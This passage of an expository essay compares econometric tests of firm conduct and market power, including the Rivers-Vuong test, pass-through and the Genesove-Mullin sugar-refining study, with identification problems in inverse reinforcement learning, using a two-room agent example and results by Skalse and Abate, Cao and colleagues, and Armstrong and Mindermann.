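The carmakers' accounting profits seem to contradict this explanation, since they were about 74% higher in 1955 than in 1954. Bresnahan argues that they are misleading because accountants spread the cost of factories and new designs over many years, so a year of high sales looks profitable even if the markup on each car is small. A temporary fall in production costs is a more serious alternative, since it would also raise sales and lower prices. But costs would have had to rise again within a year, and the fall would not obviously have lowered prices most for cars similar to a rival's model.

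Current tests of conduct examine the costs that each account of the firms' conduct implies. In the merger example, the two firms each charged 60 and sold 40 units, which fit either Bertrand competition with costs of 40 or joint pricing with costs of 20. Suppose they are pricing jointly and firm 2's cost rises by 6 while firm 1's stays the same. Firm 2 raises its price to 63. Firm 1 keeps its price at 60, but its sales rise to 43 as buyers switch to it. An economist who assumes Bertrand pricing calculates firm 1's markup as half its sales, or 21.5, and wrongly infers that its cost has fallen from 40 to 38.5. An economist who assumes joint pricing correctly infers that firm 1's cost is still 20.

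If this happened in many markets, the Bertrand assumption would imply that firms' costs tend to fall when their rivals' costs rise, which would be hard to explain. This test uses the rival's cost as the instrument.

The method in *Testing Firm Conduct* applies this reasoning to thousands of products at once. The researchers first estimate demand and compute the markups and costs that each account of conduct implies. They then remove the part of cost that observable factors such as transport can explain, and check whether the remainder, the implied cost shock, moves with the instruments. With a single instrument *z*, measured after the same adjustment, the lack of fit of an account is

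(average of *z* × implied cost shock)² / (average of *z*²)

With unlimited data and a correct model of demand and cost, this would be zero for the true account.

The Anderson-Rubin test checks separately whether each account of firms' conduct has zero lack of fit. Estimated demand curves always contain some error, and with enough data even small errors will make the test reject every account, including the true one. The Rivers-Vuong test instead compares two accounts to see which fits better. It divides the difference in their lack of fit by a measure of the statistical uncertainty in that difference, and a result above 1.96 or below −1.96 counts as clear evidence that one fits better. *Testing Firm Conduct* compares the Rivers-Vuong test to the legal standard of preponderance of the evidence, and the Anderson-Rubin test to proof beyond reasonable doubt.

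A test between two models of conduct may favour one even when both are wrong. Suppose that firms choose quantities, as in the Cournot model, but the economist compares only perfect competition with Bertrand pricing. In one example in the paper, instruments based on changes in rivals' costs favour perfect competition, while those based on differences in the firms' own products can favour Bertrand. The researchers therefore advise running a separate test with each group of instruments, because pooling them could hide such a disagreement. They treat a disagreement as a sign that something in the model is badly wrong.

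Instruments can also be too weak to favour either account. A firm that charges one price across a whole country will hardly react when a rival's costs rise in one town, whether the two compete or collude. No valid instrument can distinguish an account in which firms add 50% to their cost from one in which they add 200%, because under both accounts markups move only when costs do, and a valid instrument is by definition unrelated to the unobserved part of cost. To detect weak instruments, the researchers compute a statistic that is low when the instruments barely predict the implied cost shocks under either account. With two to nine instruments, the Rivers-Vuong test seldom prefers an account by mistake. Its main risk is failing to reject a false account, and an economist who did not check the instruments might then conclude that the two accounts were about equally good.

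The paper applies the method to yogurt sold in American supermarkets, using 205,123 observations from 1,309 stores in 2010. It compares five accounts of how manufacturers and supermarkets set prices. Collusion among the manufacturers would have required negative marginal costs for 32% of the observations, so the researchers could drop it without a formal test. The Anderson-Rubin test rejected the other four, as expected in such a large sample. The Rivers-Vuong test clearly supported the account in which manufacturers choose the retail price and pay the supermarket a fixed fee when it used either of two groups of instruments (the number of products on sale, or the age and income of local people). It could not single out one account with the other two groups (rivals' transport costs, or the similarity of competing products), which the researchers attributed to weak instruments.

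This conclusion may be slightly too simple. Rivals' transport costs were a strong instrument for one comparison, between manufacturers setting the retail price and supermarkets setting it after buying at marginal cost. The result, −1.99, narrowly favoured supermarkets setting the price. After a correction for comparing several accounts at once, the evidence was too weak to exclude manufacturers' pricing, so the researchers did not count this as a conflict. But Sofia Villas-Boas had also concluded, in an earlier study of yogurt pricing, that supermarkets set the price. The question matters beyond yogurt because Miller and Weinberg, in their study of the MillerCoors venture, assumed that brewers in effect set the retail price of beer.

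All these tests need an estimate of demand. *A Price-Regression Test of Collusive Conduct* proposes a test that does not, for markets where each firm sells several products. A firm that colludes with another considers its partner's products when it sets prices, just as it does its own. The test therefore uses two regressions of prices on the features of other products. One groups the suspected partner's products with the firm's own and the other does not, and the Rivers-Vuong test compares how well they fit. In the South Korean car market, the test indicated that brands with the same parent company maximise their joint profit and that separate companies do not collude. It found no sign of collusion among instant-noodle makers in the 2010s, although the country's competition authority had long suspected them.

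Without a demand estimate, economists must instead assume that marginal cost does not vary with output and that a rival's product features do not affect a firm's own costs. The second assumption could fail if firms buy the same ingredients. If one noodle maker launched a product with a lot of beef, the price of beef might rise for the others, and they might raise their prices without colluding.

### Pass-through

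A cost increase that hits every firm can also help an economist identify conduct, if the economist knows its size. With equal prices, Bertrand pricing in the two-firm market requires 100 − *p* = 2 × (*p* − *c*), which gives *p* = (100 + 2*c*)/3. Joint pricing requires 100 − *p* = *p* − *c*, which gives *p* = (100 + *c*)/2. A tax of 6 per unit on both firms therefore raises the price by 4 under Bertrand pricing and by 3 under joint pricing. The share of a cost increase that reaches the price is called pass-through, and here it is two thirds under Bertrand pricing and one half under joint pricing.

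If the price rises by 3, an economist who assumes Bertrand pricing will infer that costs rose by 4.5 and can see from the tax law that this is wrong. But if the economist knows only that an ingredient has become more expensive, but not by how much, a price rise of 3 could mean either joint pricing and a cost increase of 6 or Bertrand pricing and a cost increase of 4.5.

Pass-through also depends on the shape of the demand curve. If buyers always cut their purchases by 2% when the price rises by 1%, a monopolist charges twice its marginal cost, so a tax of 6 raises its price by 12. The same tax would raise the price by 6 in a competitive industry with constant marginal cost. High pass-through therefore suggests market power under this kind of demand, but competition under straight-line demand. In *Testing static oligopoly models*, Genesove and Mullin (1998) met this problem in American sugar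 refining, where several forms of demand fitted their data about equally well. With straight-line demand, a monopolist would have passed on half of any cost increase, but with constant percentage responses it would have raised its summer price by about ten times the increase. They point out that attempts to infer conduct only from how prices respond to costs, as in early studies of cigarette taxes, depend fundamentally on the form of demand the economist assumes.

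Pass-through also depends on the shape of the cost curve. In the rotation example, the competitive industry with rising cost and the monopolist with constant cost would each pass on exactly half of a tax, so even a tax of known size could not distinguish them. Pass-through is most useful in combination with other evidence. According to *A Price-Regression Test of Collusive Conduct*, Dearing and colleagues used it to guide the choice of instruments, because two accounts with different pass-through predict different price changes when an instrument moves costs.

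### Collusion that varies with demand

Bresnahan's method measures how the price responds to changes in demand and infers from this how far the price is above marginal cost. Corts (1998), in *Conduct parameters and the measurement of market power*, objected that the response does not always indicate the markup. It does in models where firms make each period's decision without regard to other periods. But a cartel also has to stop its members from cheating, and the temptation to cheat varies with demand, so the cartel's price can respond to demand in a way that misrepresents its markup.

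The rotation example illustrates the objection. Several firms with marginal costs of 20 collude, and each knows that if it undercuts the others, it will take the whole market's profit for one period and then lose its share of future cartel profits. Suppose that cheating becomes worthwhile once the cartel's joint profit exceeds 1,600 per period. When demand is 100 − *Q*, the monopoly price of 60 yields a profit of 40 × 40 = 1,600, which the cartel can just sustain. When demand rotates to 140 − 2*Q*, the monopoly price of 80 would yield 60 × 30 = 1,800, and firms would cheat. The cartel therefore has to lower its price to 60, where it sells 40 units and earns 1,600 again.

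The rotation has left price and quantity unchanged, as it would in a perfectly competitive industry whose marginal cost is 20 + *Q*. An economist using Bresnahan's method would therefore estimate θ at 0, although price is three times marginal cost before and after the rotation. With the true costs, the economist would estimate θ at 1 before the rotation and one half after it. Without them, the economist would mistake a cartel that restrains itself when demand is strong for an industry with no market power and a marginal cost that rises with output.

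The arithmetic is invented, but economists have a theory of such behaviour. Genesove and Mullin cite a model by Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner in which collusion is hardest to sustain when current demand is high relative to future demand. In such a market, the variable that rotates demand also changes conduct, so it is not a valid instrument for measuring the average level of conduct. Matsumura and Otani note that assuming firms decide period by period would mitigate the problem, but an investigator who suspects a cartel can hardly start from that assumption. Later researchers have derived estimators that allow for this kind of collusion, in some cases using data on individual firms.

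### A check against known costs

Economists mostly use the method where they cannot observe costs, so it is hard to judge how much these problems matter in practice. Genesove and Mullin found an exception in the sugar refineries of the American East Coast between 1890 and 1914. Refining was simple, with 107.5 pounds of raw sugar making 100 pounds of refined sugar, and trade journals published the prices of both. Other costs, such as labour, fuel and barrels, came to about 26 cents per 100 pounds of refined sugar, according to refiners' testimony and later government audits. (All amounts are in 1898 dollars.) With raw sugar at its average price of $3.30 per 100 pounds, marginal cost was about $3.81, and refined sugar sold for $4.03.

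With these figures they could calculate θ directly by rearranging the basic condition as θ = (markup / price) × (elasticity of demand), where the elasticity is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. θ was about 0.10, the same as for ten identical Cournot firms. The industry's structure would suggest a higher value, since there were about six firms on average and the largest, the American Sugar Refining Company, had 63% of the market. Genesove and Mullin think the threat of new refineries or foreign imports probably kept prices down.

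They then estimated θ again without using the cost records. Demand for sugar rotated every summer, when canners needed it to preserve fruit. Buyers became less sensitive to price, and the highest price anyone would pay, assuming straight-line demand, rose by $2.09, from $5.82 to $7.91. The price charged should then have risen by $2.09 × θ/(1 + θ), which is about $1.05 for a monopolist (θ = 1). The actual increase, holding the price of raw sugar constant, was about 8 cents, which implies that θ was about 0.04.

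| | θ | Raw sugar per 100 lb refined | Other costs per 100 lb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct evidence | 0.10 | 107.5 lb | 26 cents |
| θ estimated from summer demand | 0.04 | 105.2 lb | 47 cents |
| Perfect competition assumed | 0 | 101.5 lb | 67 cents |
| Monopoly assumed | 1 | 52.9 lb | 0 cents |

The estimate of θ was less than half the directly measured value. Genesove and Mullin describe the underestimate as minimal, which is true on a scale from competition to monopoly. The estimate was precise enough to rule out a Cournot industry with nine or fewer firms, but not perfect competition. If other costs were 16 cents, the low end of the evidence, the direct value would be 0.15 and the gap would be wider.

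Estimating θ also gave better cost figures than assuming either extreme. Raw sugar was 96% pure, so making 100 pounds of refined sugar required at least 104 pounds of raw sugar. The monopoly assumption implied 53 pounds, although this estimate was very imprecise. An analyst who knew only the purity of raw sugar would have had good reason to doubt the assumption.

The Cuban Revolution allowed Genesove and Mullin to test pass-through in a quarter they had left out of their estimates. In the third quarter of 1897, imports of Cuban sugar stopped, and the price of raw sugar was 68 cents higher than a year earlier. The refined price rose by 70 cents. The model that assumed perfect competition predicted 69 cents, and the monopoly model predicted 18 cents. Giving the monopoly model the correct amount of raw sugar doubled its forecast to about 37 cents, so knowledge about costs made up for part of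 the error about conduct.

The method could also detect changes in conduct. New refineries set off price wars in 1890–92 and 1898–1900, and the estimated fall in θ during the wars was 0.11, close to the 0.13 calculated from cost records. An earlier version of the study, *Validating the Conjectural Variation Method*, reports that the method was better at detecting such differences only when the researcher imposed the assumption that costs had stayed the same. That assumption was known to be true in sugar refining, but it might well be false in an industry where a new entrant brought new technology.

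The data showed something like the problem Corts described. Measured directly, θ averaged 0.16 in the spring and 0.08 in the summer, so competition was strongest in the season that the method used to rotate demand, which made its estimate too low. The pattern fits the theory that firms collude more easily while they expect demand to grow. But markups as a share of price were nearly the same in both seasons, so the difference in θ may partly reflect how the study defined the canning season. The bias mattered little because market power was small, and Corts argued that the method would perform poorly only when θ is large. Genesove and Mullin accept that sugar was extraordinarily well suited to the method and that a failure there would have raised serious doubts about it. Its success is weaker evidence that it would work on a strong cartel, which is what an investigator would most want to detect.

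## What behaviour reveals about the reward of an agent known to optimise

The methods for measuring conduct assume that firms maximise profit. The equivalent assumption for an AI system is that the observer knows the planner, the discount factor and the effects of each action. Nobody knows all this about a real system, but any ambiguity that remains in this favourable case will also remain for an observer who knows less.

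A small example shows most of what can go wrong. An agent lives in two rooms, numbered 0 and 1, with a door between them. In each period it can stay where it is or use the door. It gets a reward of 1 each time it stays in room 1 and 0 otherwise, and its discount factor β is 0.9.

### From choice frequencies to long-run values

An agent that always took its best action would go to room 1 and stay there. Its behaviour would show that it prefers this, but not by how much. Much work on IRL therefore assumes an agent that sometimes takes an inferior action. Under the softmax rule, the probability of action *a* in state *s* is

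π(*a*|*s*) = exp(*Q*(*s*,*a*)/σ) / [sum of exp(*Q*(*s*,*a*′)/σ) over all actions *a*′]

where σ sets how noisy the choices are. *Q*(*s*,*a*) is the long-run value of taking action *a* now and following the same rule afterwards:

*Q*(*s*,*a*) = *r*(*s*,*a*) + β E[*V*(*s*′)]

*V*(*s*′) is the value of being in the next state, and E averages over the states that the action may lead to. (*V*(*s*) is σ times the logarithm of the sum in the softmax rule.) Comparing two actions in the same state makes that sum cancel:

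σ log[π(*a*|*s*)/π(*a*′|*s*)] = *Q*(*s*,*a*) − *Q*(*s*,*a*′)

So the log ratio of two choice frequencies gives only a difference in long-run value. With σ = 1, the agent in room 0 uses the door 66.5% of the time. Since log(66.5/33.5) is 0.69, using the door is worth 0.69 more to it than staying. Both actions have a reward of 0, so the whole advantage comes from better prospects in room 1. An observer who doesn't know the rewards can calculate the same 0.69 but can't tell how much of it comes from immediate reward and how much from reward expected later.

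Economists reached this rule before computer scientists did, and for a different reason. In their models of individual choice over time, known as dynamic discrete choice, people always take their best action, but the economist does not see everything that affects their payoffs. A manager deciding whether to replace a bus engine, as in John Rust's 1987 model, might know about a strange noise that is missing from the maintenance records. The economist represents such influences as a random amount added to the reward of each action. If these amounts are independent and follow the bell-like extreme value distribution, the choices look to the economist exactly like softmax choices.

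Maximum-entropy IRL instead considers the policies that match the observed agent's average behaviour and selects the most random, measured by entropy, because this choice requires the fewest assumptions beyond the data. The selected policy again follows the softmax rule, as would an agent that received a bonus for acting randomly. Rawat and Rust explain the agreement by showing that this bonus equals the average of the economist's unseen influences on the actions people choose. For instance, someone who takes an action only 1% of the time does so when the unseen influence is unusually favourable, by 4.6σ on average (−σ log 0.01).

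Rawat and Rust prefer the economists' account for people, since it is unclear why anyone would value randomness for its own sake. Some AI agents are rewarded for randomness, because developers add a bonus for it to the training reward so that the agent keeps exploring.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

Rawat and Rust count the unknowns when the observer has to infer everything. With |*S*| states and |*A*| actions, they find 1 + |*S*|(|*A*| − 1) + |*S*|²|*A*| parameters for the discount factor, the rewards and the effects of actions, and only |*S*|(|*A*| − 1) free choice probabilities. For the two rooms this makes 11 unknowns and 2 observations. (Their text calls this "more equations than unknowns", which is the wrong way round.)

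Knowing the discount factor and the environment removes most of the unknowns. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that one number per state remains free, because *n* states and *k* actions give *n* × *k* rewards but only *n* × (*k* − 1) independent observations. The two rooms have four rewards and two independent observations, which leaves two free numbers.

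These free numbers have a simple interpretation. Pick any number *h*(*s*) for each state. In every period, charge the agent *h*(*s*) for the state it is in and pay it β*h*(*s*′) for the state it reaches. Its reward becomes

*r*ₕ(*s*,*a*) = *r*(*s*,*a*) + β E[*h*(*s*′)] − *h*(*s*)

The additions and subtractions cancel over time. The agent gains β*h*(*s*′) when it reaches state *s*′ and loses *h*(*s*′) one period later, and discounting makes the two equal. Only the first subtraction, *h*(*s*₀), is never offset, but it is the same for every plan because the agent cannot change where it started, so the agent ranks its plans as before. Computer scientists call this potential-based reward shaping. Cao and colleagues prove that, for a softmax agent in one fixed environment, the only rewards that produce the observed behaviour are those that differ from one another by such shaping. *Fast Rates for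 Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, where rewards in situations the agent never meets are also undetermined.

In the example, let *h*(0) = 0 and *h*(1) = 10. Using the door from room 0 now gives a reward of 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. Staying in room 1 gives 1 + 9 − 10 = 0, and leaving it gives 0 + 0 − 10 = −10. We call the original agent the staying agent, since it is rewarded only for staying in room 1, and we call an agent with the new rewards the moving agent.

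| Action | Staying agent's reward | Moving agent's reward | Frequency, door open (both agents) | Staying agent, door locked | Moving agent, door locked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in room 0 | 0 | 0 | 33.5% | 50% | under 0.1% |
| Use door from room 0 | 0 | 9 | 66.5% | 50% | over 99.9% |
| Stay in room 1 | 1 | 0 | 84.4% | 73% | over 99.9% |
| Use door from room 1 | 0 | −10 | 15.6% | 27% | under 0.1% |

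While the door is open, the two agents behave identically. The moving agent doesn't go back and forth to collect the reward of 9 repeatedly, because it loses 10 on each return trip. But if someone locks the door while the agents are in room 0, the staying agent gains nothing from trying the handle and becomes indifferent to doing so. The moving agent tries it almost every period, because each attempt still earns a reward of 9. An observer who had inferred the wrong reward would have predicted the agent's behaviour perfectly until the door was locked. In the merger example, the two accounts of conduct likewise began to make different predictions once ownership changed.

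The example depends on rewarding the moving agent for the attempt. If it received the 9 only on reaching room 1, it would get nothing when the door was locked, and it would become indifferent too. Cao and colleagues note that if the shaping rewards depend on the state the agent actually reaches, adding them does not change optimal behaviour in any environment with the same discount factor. The two rewards then describe the same preferences. The harmful ambiguity arises because every attempt succeeds while the door is open, so we cannot tell from the agent's behaviour whether it values the attempt or the arrival.

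### What each standard planner leaves ambiguous

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out this ambiguity exactly for the three usual planners. The first is the softmax rule above, which they call maximal causal entropy. The second, the Boltzmann-rational planner, also applies a softmax, but to long-run values calculated as if the agent would act optimally from the next period on. The third is the optimal planner.

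For both noisy planners, behaviour determines the reward up to shaping and what Skalse and Abate call redistribution. Redistribution changes the rewards for particular outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward. It also allows any reward for outcomes that never happen, such as passing through a locked door. Neither shaping nor redistribution changes how the reward ranks policies in the environment where the agent was observed, so neither matters if the observer uses the inferred reward only there.

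Optimal behaviour reveals much less. It fits any reward that makes the same actions best in each state, so an optimal agent would move to room 1 and stay there whether the reward for staying was 1 or 1,000. The observer learns the agent's best plan but usually not how it ranks the others, and so cannot predict what it would choose if the best plan became unavailable.

Noise helps the observer only if how often it changes the agent's choice depends on what is at stake. Some early IRL methods assumed that a "wind" sometimes blows the agent off course. In *The Econometrics of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, O'Briant (2024) simulated agents on small grids that took the best action with probability 0.7 and otherwise picked one at random. In the two rooms, such an agent would take the better action 85% of the time, however large or small the advantage. O'Briant found that wind leaves the reward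 only partly identified, and that replacing it with the economists' unseen influences on payoffs restores full identification when rewards depend only on the agent's position. The observer therefore has to know the source of the noise as well as its amount.

How an agent discounts the future also affects what its behaviour reveals about its reward. People often seem to discount hyperbolically, giving a reward *t* periods away a weight such as 1/(1 + *t*), and this can make them change their minds. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of a person who gets a reward of −1 for buying a gym membership, −16 for exercising in the next period and 30 from better health in the period after that. Before joining, the person values the whole plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, and so buys the membership.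 Once at the gym, the person values exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1, and so doesn't exercise. Skalse and Abate show that IRL cannot generally infer enough about such an agent's reward to identify the correct optimal policy, even when the observer knows how the agent discounts.

For all three standard planners, Skalse and Abate prove that a reward inferred in one environment may fail in another, however similar the two are. Suppose the door from room 0 works half the time. Adding 1,000 to the reward when it works and subtracting 1,000 when it sticks changes nothing on average, so behaviour cannot rule out these extra rewards. If someone oils the door and it works 51% of the time, the extra rewards add 0.51 × 1,000 − 0.49 × 1,000 = 20 per attempt on average, which outweighs everything else. A small change in the discount factor can have a similar effect. These are worst cases, and few agents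 are likely to have large rewards that cancel so exactly. The theorems don't establish how large the error would usually be.

### Fixing part of the reward in advance

Economists often remove the ambiguity by assuming that they know the reward of one action in each state. Rawat and Rust call it an anchor action. Under the softmax rule, *Q*(*s*,*a*) − *V*(*s*) = σ log π(*a*|*s*), so the known reward and the frequency of the anchor action give one equation for each state's value. Suppose the observer of the two rooms correctly assumes that using the door always pays 0. The equations are then

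*V*(0) = 0.9 × *V*(1) − log 0.665

*V*(1) = 0.9 × *V*(0) − log 0.156

The solution is about 10.9 for room 0 and 11.7 for room 1. The same relation then gives the reward for staying in room 1 as 0.1 × 11.7 + log 0.844, which equals the true value of 1.

Suppose instead that the observer assumes doing nothing earns no reward and sets the reward for staying to 0 in both rooms. The calculation then produces exactly the moving agent's rewards, 9 for going to room 1 and −10 for leaving it. Because of the mistake about the reward for staying, the observer would predict that the agent will keep trying a locked door forever. The same assumption would be wrong for an AI system that values the state it is already in, though it would be a natural one to make.

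An anchor is easier to defend when the agent can leave permanently. Rawat and Rust describe a study in which Lee, Sudhir and Wang assumed that readers who abandon a serialised story get nothing further from it. In a field experiment, the model they estimated from the control group accurately predicted how the treatment group would behave. This is better evidence for the assumption than a good fit to the original data, because a wrong anchor would fit those data equally well.

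The observer can also restrict the form of the reward, for example by assuming that it depends only on the agent's state. In the two rooms, the log ratio for using the door in room 0 would then equal the log ratio for staying in room 1, because both would measure the future advantage of room 1. The observed values are 0.69 and 1.69, so the observer could reject the restriction. Being testable is an advantage over anchor actions, which always fit because they leave as many unknown rewards as observations.

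A correct restriction can make the inferred reward useful in new conditions. Rawat and Rust report an experiment in which Fu, Luo and Levine trained a simulated four-legged ant and then disabled two of its legs. An ant trained to imitate expert behaviour failed completely, while one trained on a reward separated from its shaping terms developed a new crawling gait. The theory behind this separation requires that the reward depend only on the state and that the outcome of each action be certain. If the reward also depends on actions, as it usually does in economics, the separation is no longer unique.

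### Watching the agent in a second environment

Locking the door can expose a wrong reward, and it can also help the observer find the right one. When the door is locked, both actions leave the agent in the same room, so the log ratios measure only differences in immediate reward. They are 0 in room 0 and 1 in room 1. Since the immediate rewards in room 0 are equal, the 0.69 from the open door must come entirely from the future, so being in room 1 is worth 0.69/0.9 = 0.76 more than being in room 0. The reward for staying in room 1 therefore exceeds the reward for staying in room 0 by 0.1 × 0.76 + log(84.4/33.5), or 0.08 + 0.92 = 1. The observer now knows all four rewards except for a constant added to each, which would not affect behaviour.

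Cao and colleagues prove that, in general, two environments identify a softmax agent's reward up to a constant if they differ enough in how actions change the state or in how much the agent discounts the future. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates this condition in terms of shaping. A wrong reward can explain the agent's behaviour in both environments only if shaping can turn the true reward into it in each one, possibly with different values of *h*. The moving agent's reward does not meet this condition because, with the door locked, shaping adds the same amount to both actions in a room, so it cannot add 9 to one and 0 to the other.

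Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn the condition into one that a computer can check. For each action *a*, write the block of numbers

[*I* − β₁*T*ₐ¹, *I* − β₂*T*ₐ²]

where *T*ₐ¹ and *T*ₐ² contain the probabilities of moving between states in the two environments, β₁ and β₂ are the discount factors, and *I* is the identity matrix. Stack the blocks for all actions. The reward is identified up to a constant exactly when the number of independent rows, called the rank, is 2|*S*| − 1. The open and locked doors give a rank of 3, as two states require. On a grid of 100 squares, Rolland and colleagues recovered the reward by observing agents under two levels of random slipping.

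A deadline can sometimes replace the second environment. In the last period the agent has no future to plan for, so its choices reveal immediate rewards, and its earlier choices then reveal the value of what follows. A result in Cao and colleagues implies that two periods starting in room 0 would be enough, as long as rewards stay the same throughout and the observer knows what the agent receives at the end.

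Changing the environment while the reward stays the same resembles a demand rotation, and it needs a similar exclusion restriction. If locking the door also made the agent value room 1 more, the observer would be comparing two different rewards.

The weak-instrument problem also has a counterpart. If the door jammed one time in a hundred instead of being locked, the rank would still be 3 and the reward still identified in principle. But in room 0 the staying agent would use the door 66.5% of the time and the moving agent 66.7%, so an observer would need more than 100,000 choices to tell them apart reliably. Rolland and colleagues warn that small errors in estimating the effects of actions can make the rank misleading, and give a stricter test that allows for such errors.

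An observer who can design the agent's environments can make them differ in useful ways. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) shows that if an optimal agent's reward depends only on its state, and the observer can choose any effects for the agent's actions, a small number of experiments reveals everything about the reward that behaviour can reveal. The number required grows only with the logarithm of the size of the problem. The remaining uncertainty is mostly about units, like whether profit is measured in cents or dollars. But no experiment can rule out that the agent has no preferences at all, because an agent indifferent to everything could behave in any way.

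Some preferences stay hidden however many environments the observer tries. Suppose the agent also gets a reward of 5 on sunny days. Since it can't affect the weather, this reward never influences its choices. Rolland and colleagues prove that any variable that changes regardless of the agent's actions makes full identification impossible. The missing information is harmless while the agent can't control the variable, but it could matter a great deal if someone later gave the agent that control, as developers may do when they connect an AI system to new tools.

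For many purposes the observer needs only to predict the agent's behaviour, which can require less than identifying its reward. If watching the agent in a third environment would add nothing to what the first two reveal about its reward, then every reward that fits the first two predicts the same behaviour in the third. Rolland and colleagues tested this on a grid where wind pushed the agent. After the observer had seen the agent in four environments with different winds, further environments added no information about the reward, so the observer could predict behaviour under any other wind.

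The same was true in a standard economic model of a firm that invests while its productivity varies by chance. Two environments with different amounts of variation gave a rank of 552, below the 799 needed to identify the reward, but they were enough to predict the firm's investment when productivity varied much more. Adding the assumption that the reward depended only on sales, remaining capital and investment identified it exactly. Similarly, a competition authority may not need to know a firm's costs if every combination of cost and conduct that fits the data gives the same forecast.

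### Mistaken beliefs and unusual rewards

All of this assumes that the agent understands what its actions do. Suppose the door is locked, but the staying agent believes it is open and never learns otherwise. In room 0 it tries the door 66.5% of the time, as it would if the door worked. An observer who knows that the door is locked, and assumes that the agent knows it too, will conclude that the agent gets a reward of 0.69 just for trying the door.

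In general, if the agent believes that the next state has probability *p̂* when the true probability is *p*, its behaviour is the same as that of a well-informed agent with the reward

*r*(*s*,*a*) + β × [sum of (*p̂*(*s*′|*s*,*a*) − *p*(*s*′|*s*,*a*)) × *V*(*s*′) over all next states *s*′]

where *V* is the value that the mistaken agent assigns to each state. This follows from the softmax equations in Rawat and Rust, because the extra term gives every action the long-run value that the mistaken agent attaches to it. Economists usually exclude the problem by assuming "rational expectations", meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. Rawat and Rust point out that "model-free" IRL methods, which learn from observed changes of state without estimating their probabilities, make the same assumption implicitly.

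One way to separate an agent's beliefs from its rewards is to change what it knows. For example, an agent might keep trying to open a locked door. If it stops after someone shows it the lock, a mistaken belief better explains its earlier attempts. If it keeps trying, it may value the attempt itself, or it may not have understood what it saw. The test also assumes that seeing the lock doesn't change what the agent wants.

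Alternatively, an observer who knows the reward can use behaviour to infer beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis by Anderson, Rosen, Rust and Wong, who assumed that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. They also restricted the form the server's beliefs could take. With these assumptions, they could infer from each player's serve directions how that player thought direction affected the chance of winning. They concluded that players served suboptimally because their beliefs were distorted.

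The assumption about rewards is unusually plausible in tennis, but it could still fail. A player protecting a sore shoulder might avoid certain serves while knowing that they win more points, and the method would misclassify this as a false belief. The method also assumes that players choose well given what they believe. Rawat and Rust note that there has been relatively little work on telling whether poor decisions come from mistaken beliefs or from an inability to find the best action.

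## Separating an agent's objective from its abilities

The results on inferring rewards have so far assumed that the observer knows how the agent plans. A real AI system may look only a few steps ahead, misunderstand its tools or make mistakes that no softmax rule describes. The observer then has to infer both the planner and the reward from one policy. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone cannot identify the two, because every possible reward fits the agent's behaviour under some planner.

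### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the environment and the agent's policy perfectly. The observer can therefore already predict everything the agent will do, and would learn nothing from watching it further. The task is to find a planner *p* and a reward *R* such that *p*(*R*) is the observed policy. Any reward satisfies this condition when paired with a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs that policy, so the observer cannot rule out any reward from the agent's behaviour alone.

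This proof uses a planner that ignores its reward. An observer who doubts that this counts as a planner can exclude it only by specifying what a planner must be like, and the agent's behaviour does not provide that information.

Three "degenerate" pairs of this sort fit any agent. Suppose the agent in the two-room example always goes to room 1 and stays there. The table compares the ordinary explanation with the degenerate ones.

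| Planner | Reward | What would be good for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal: takes the best action for the long run | 1 for staying in room 1, 0 otherwise | Being in room 1 |
| Indifferent: leaves room 0 and stays in room 1, whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Nothing in particular |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for leaving room 0 or staying in room 1, 0 otherwise | Whatever it already does |
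| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for leaving room 0 or staying in room 1, 0 otherwise | The opposite of what it does |

The anti-greedy explanation reverses both the planner and the reward, and the two reversals cancel out. Reversing both parts of the ordinary explanation also leaves the behavior unchanged. An agent that gets −1 for staying in room 1 and plans as badly as possible will still go there and stay.

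All these explanations predict the same behaviour, so someone who only wants a forecast for this agent need not choose between them. The choice matters for helping the agent, or for predicting what it would do if it became better at planning. With a good planner, an agent that gets −1 for staying in room 1 would leave and not come back. AI developers face this prediction problem whenever they expect a more capable successor to inherit a system's objective.

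Armstrong and Mindermann also use a result by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever plan someone chooses on an agent's behalf without knowing its reward, some reward makes the loss at least half the maximum possible. Suppose the largest gap between the best and worst plans under any reward is 100 points. Under the reward that produces this gap, the chosen plan either falls at least 50 points short of the best or beats the worst by at least 50. In the second case, reversing the reward makes the worst plan the best, and the chosen plan falls at least 50 points short of it. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2018), the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, thought this part added little to the earlier result and advised more emphasis on what the paper proves about simplicity.

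### Why simplicity does not help

Preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data, as scientists usually do, does not rule out the degenerate pairs. They look contrived, but they are very simple when measured by Kolmogorov complexity, as Armstrong and Mindermann do. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it.

In any pair that fits, applying the planner to the reward produces the policy, so the pair can't be much simpler than the policy. The three degenerate pairs each consist of the policy and a few extra instructions, such as "give 1 point for whatever the policy does, then pick the action with the most points", so they are close to the minimum complexity. The double negative of any sensible explanation is about as simple as the original, since it needs only two changes of sign.

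They also conjecture, without proof, that a sensible explanation of a human being is probably much longer than the minimum. It would have to specify how strongly each bias affects each decision. For example, the last digits of people's social security numbers can influence how much they will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and sometimes change their minds when someone argues with them.

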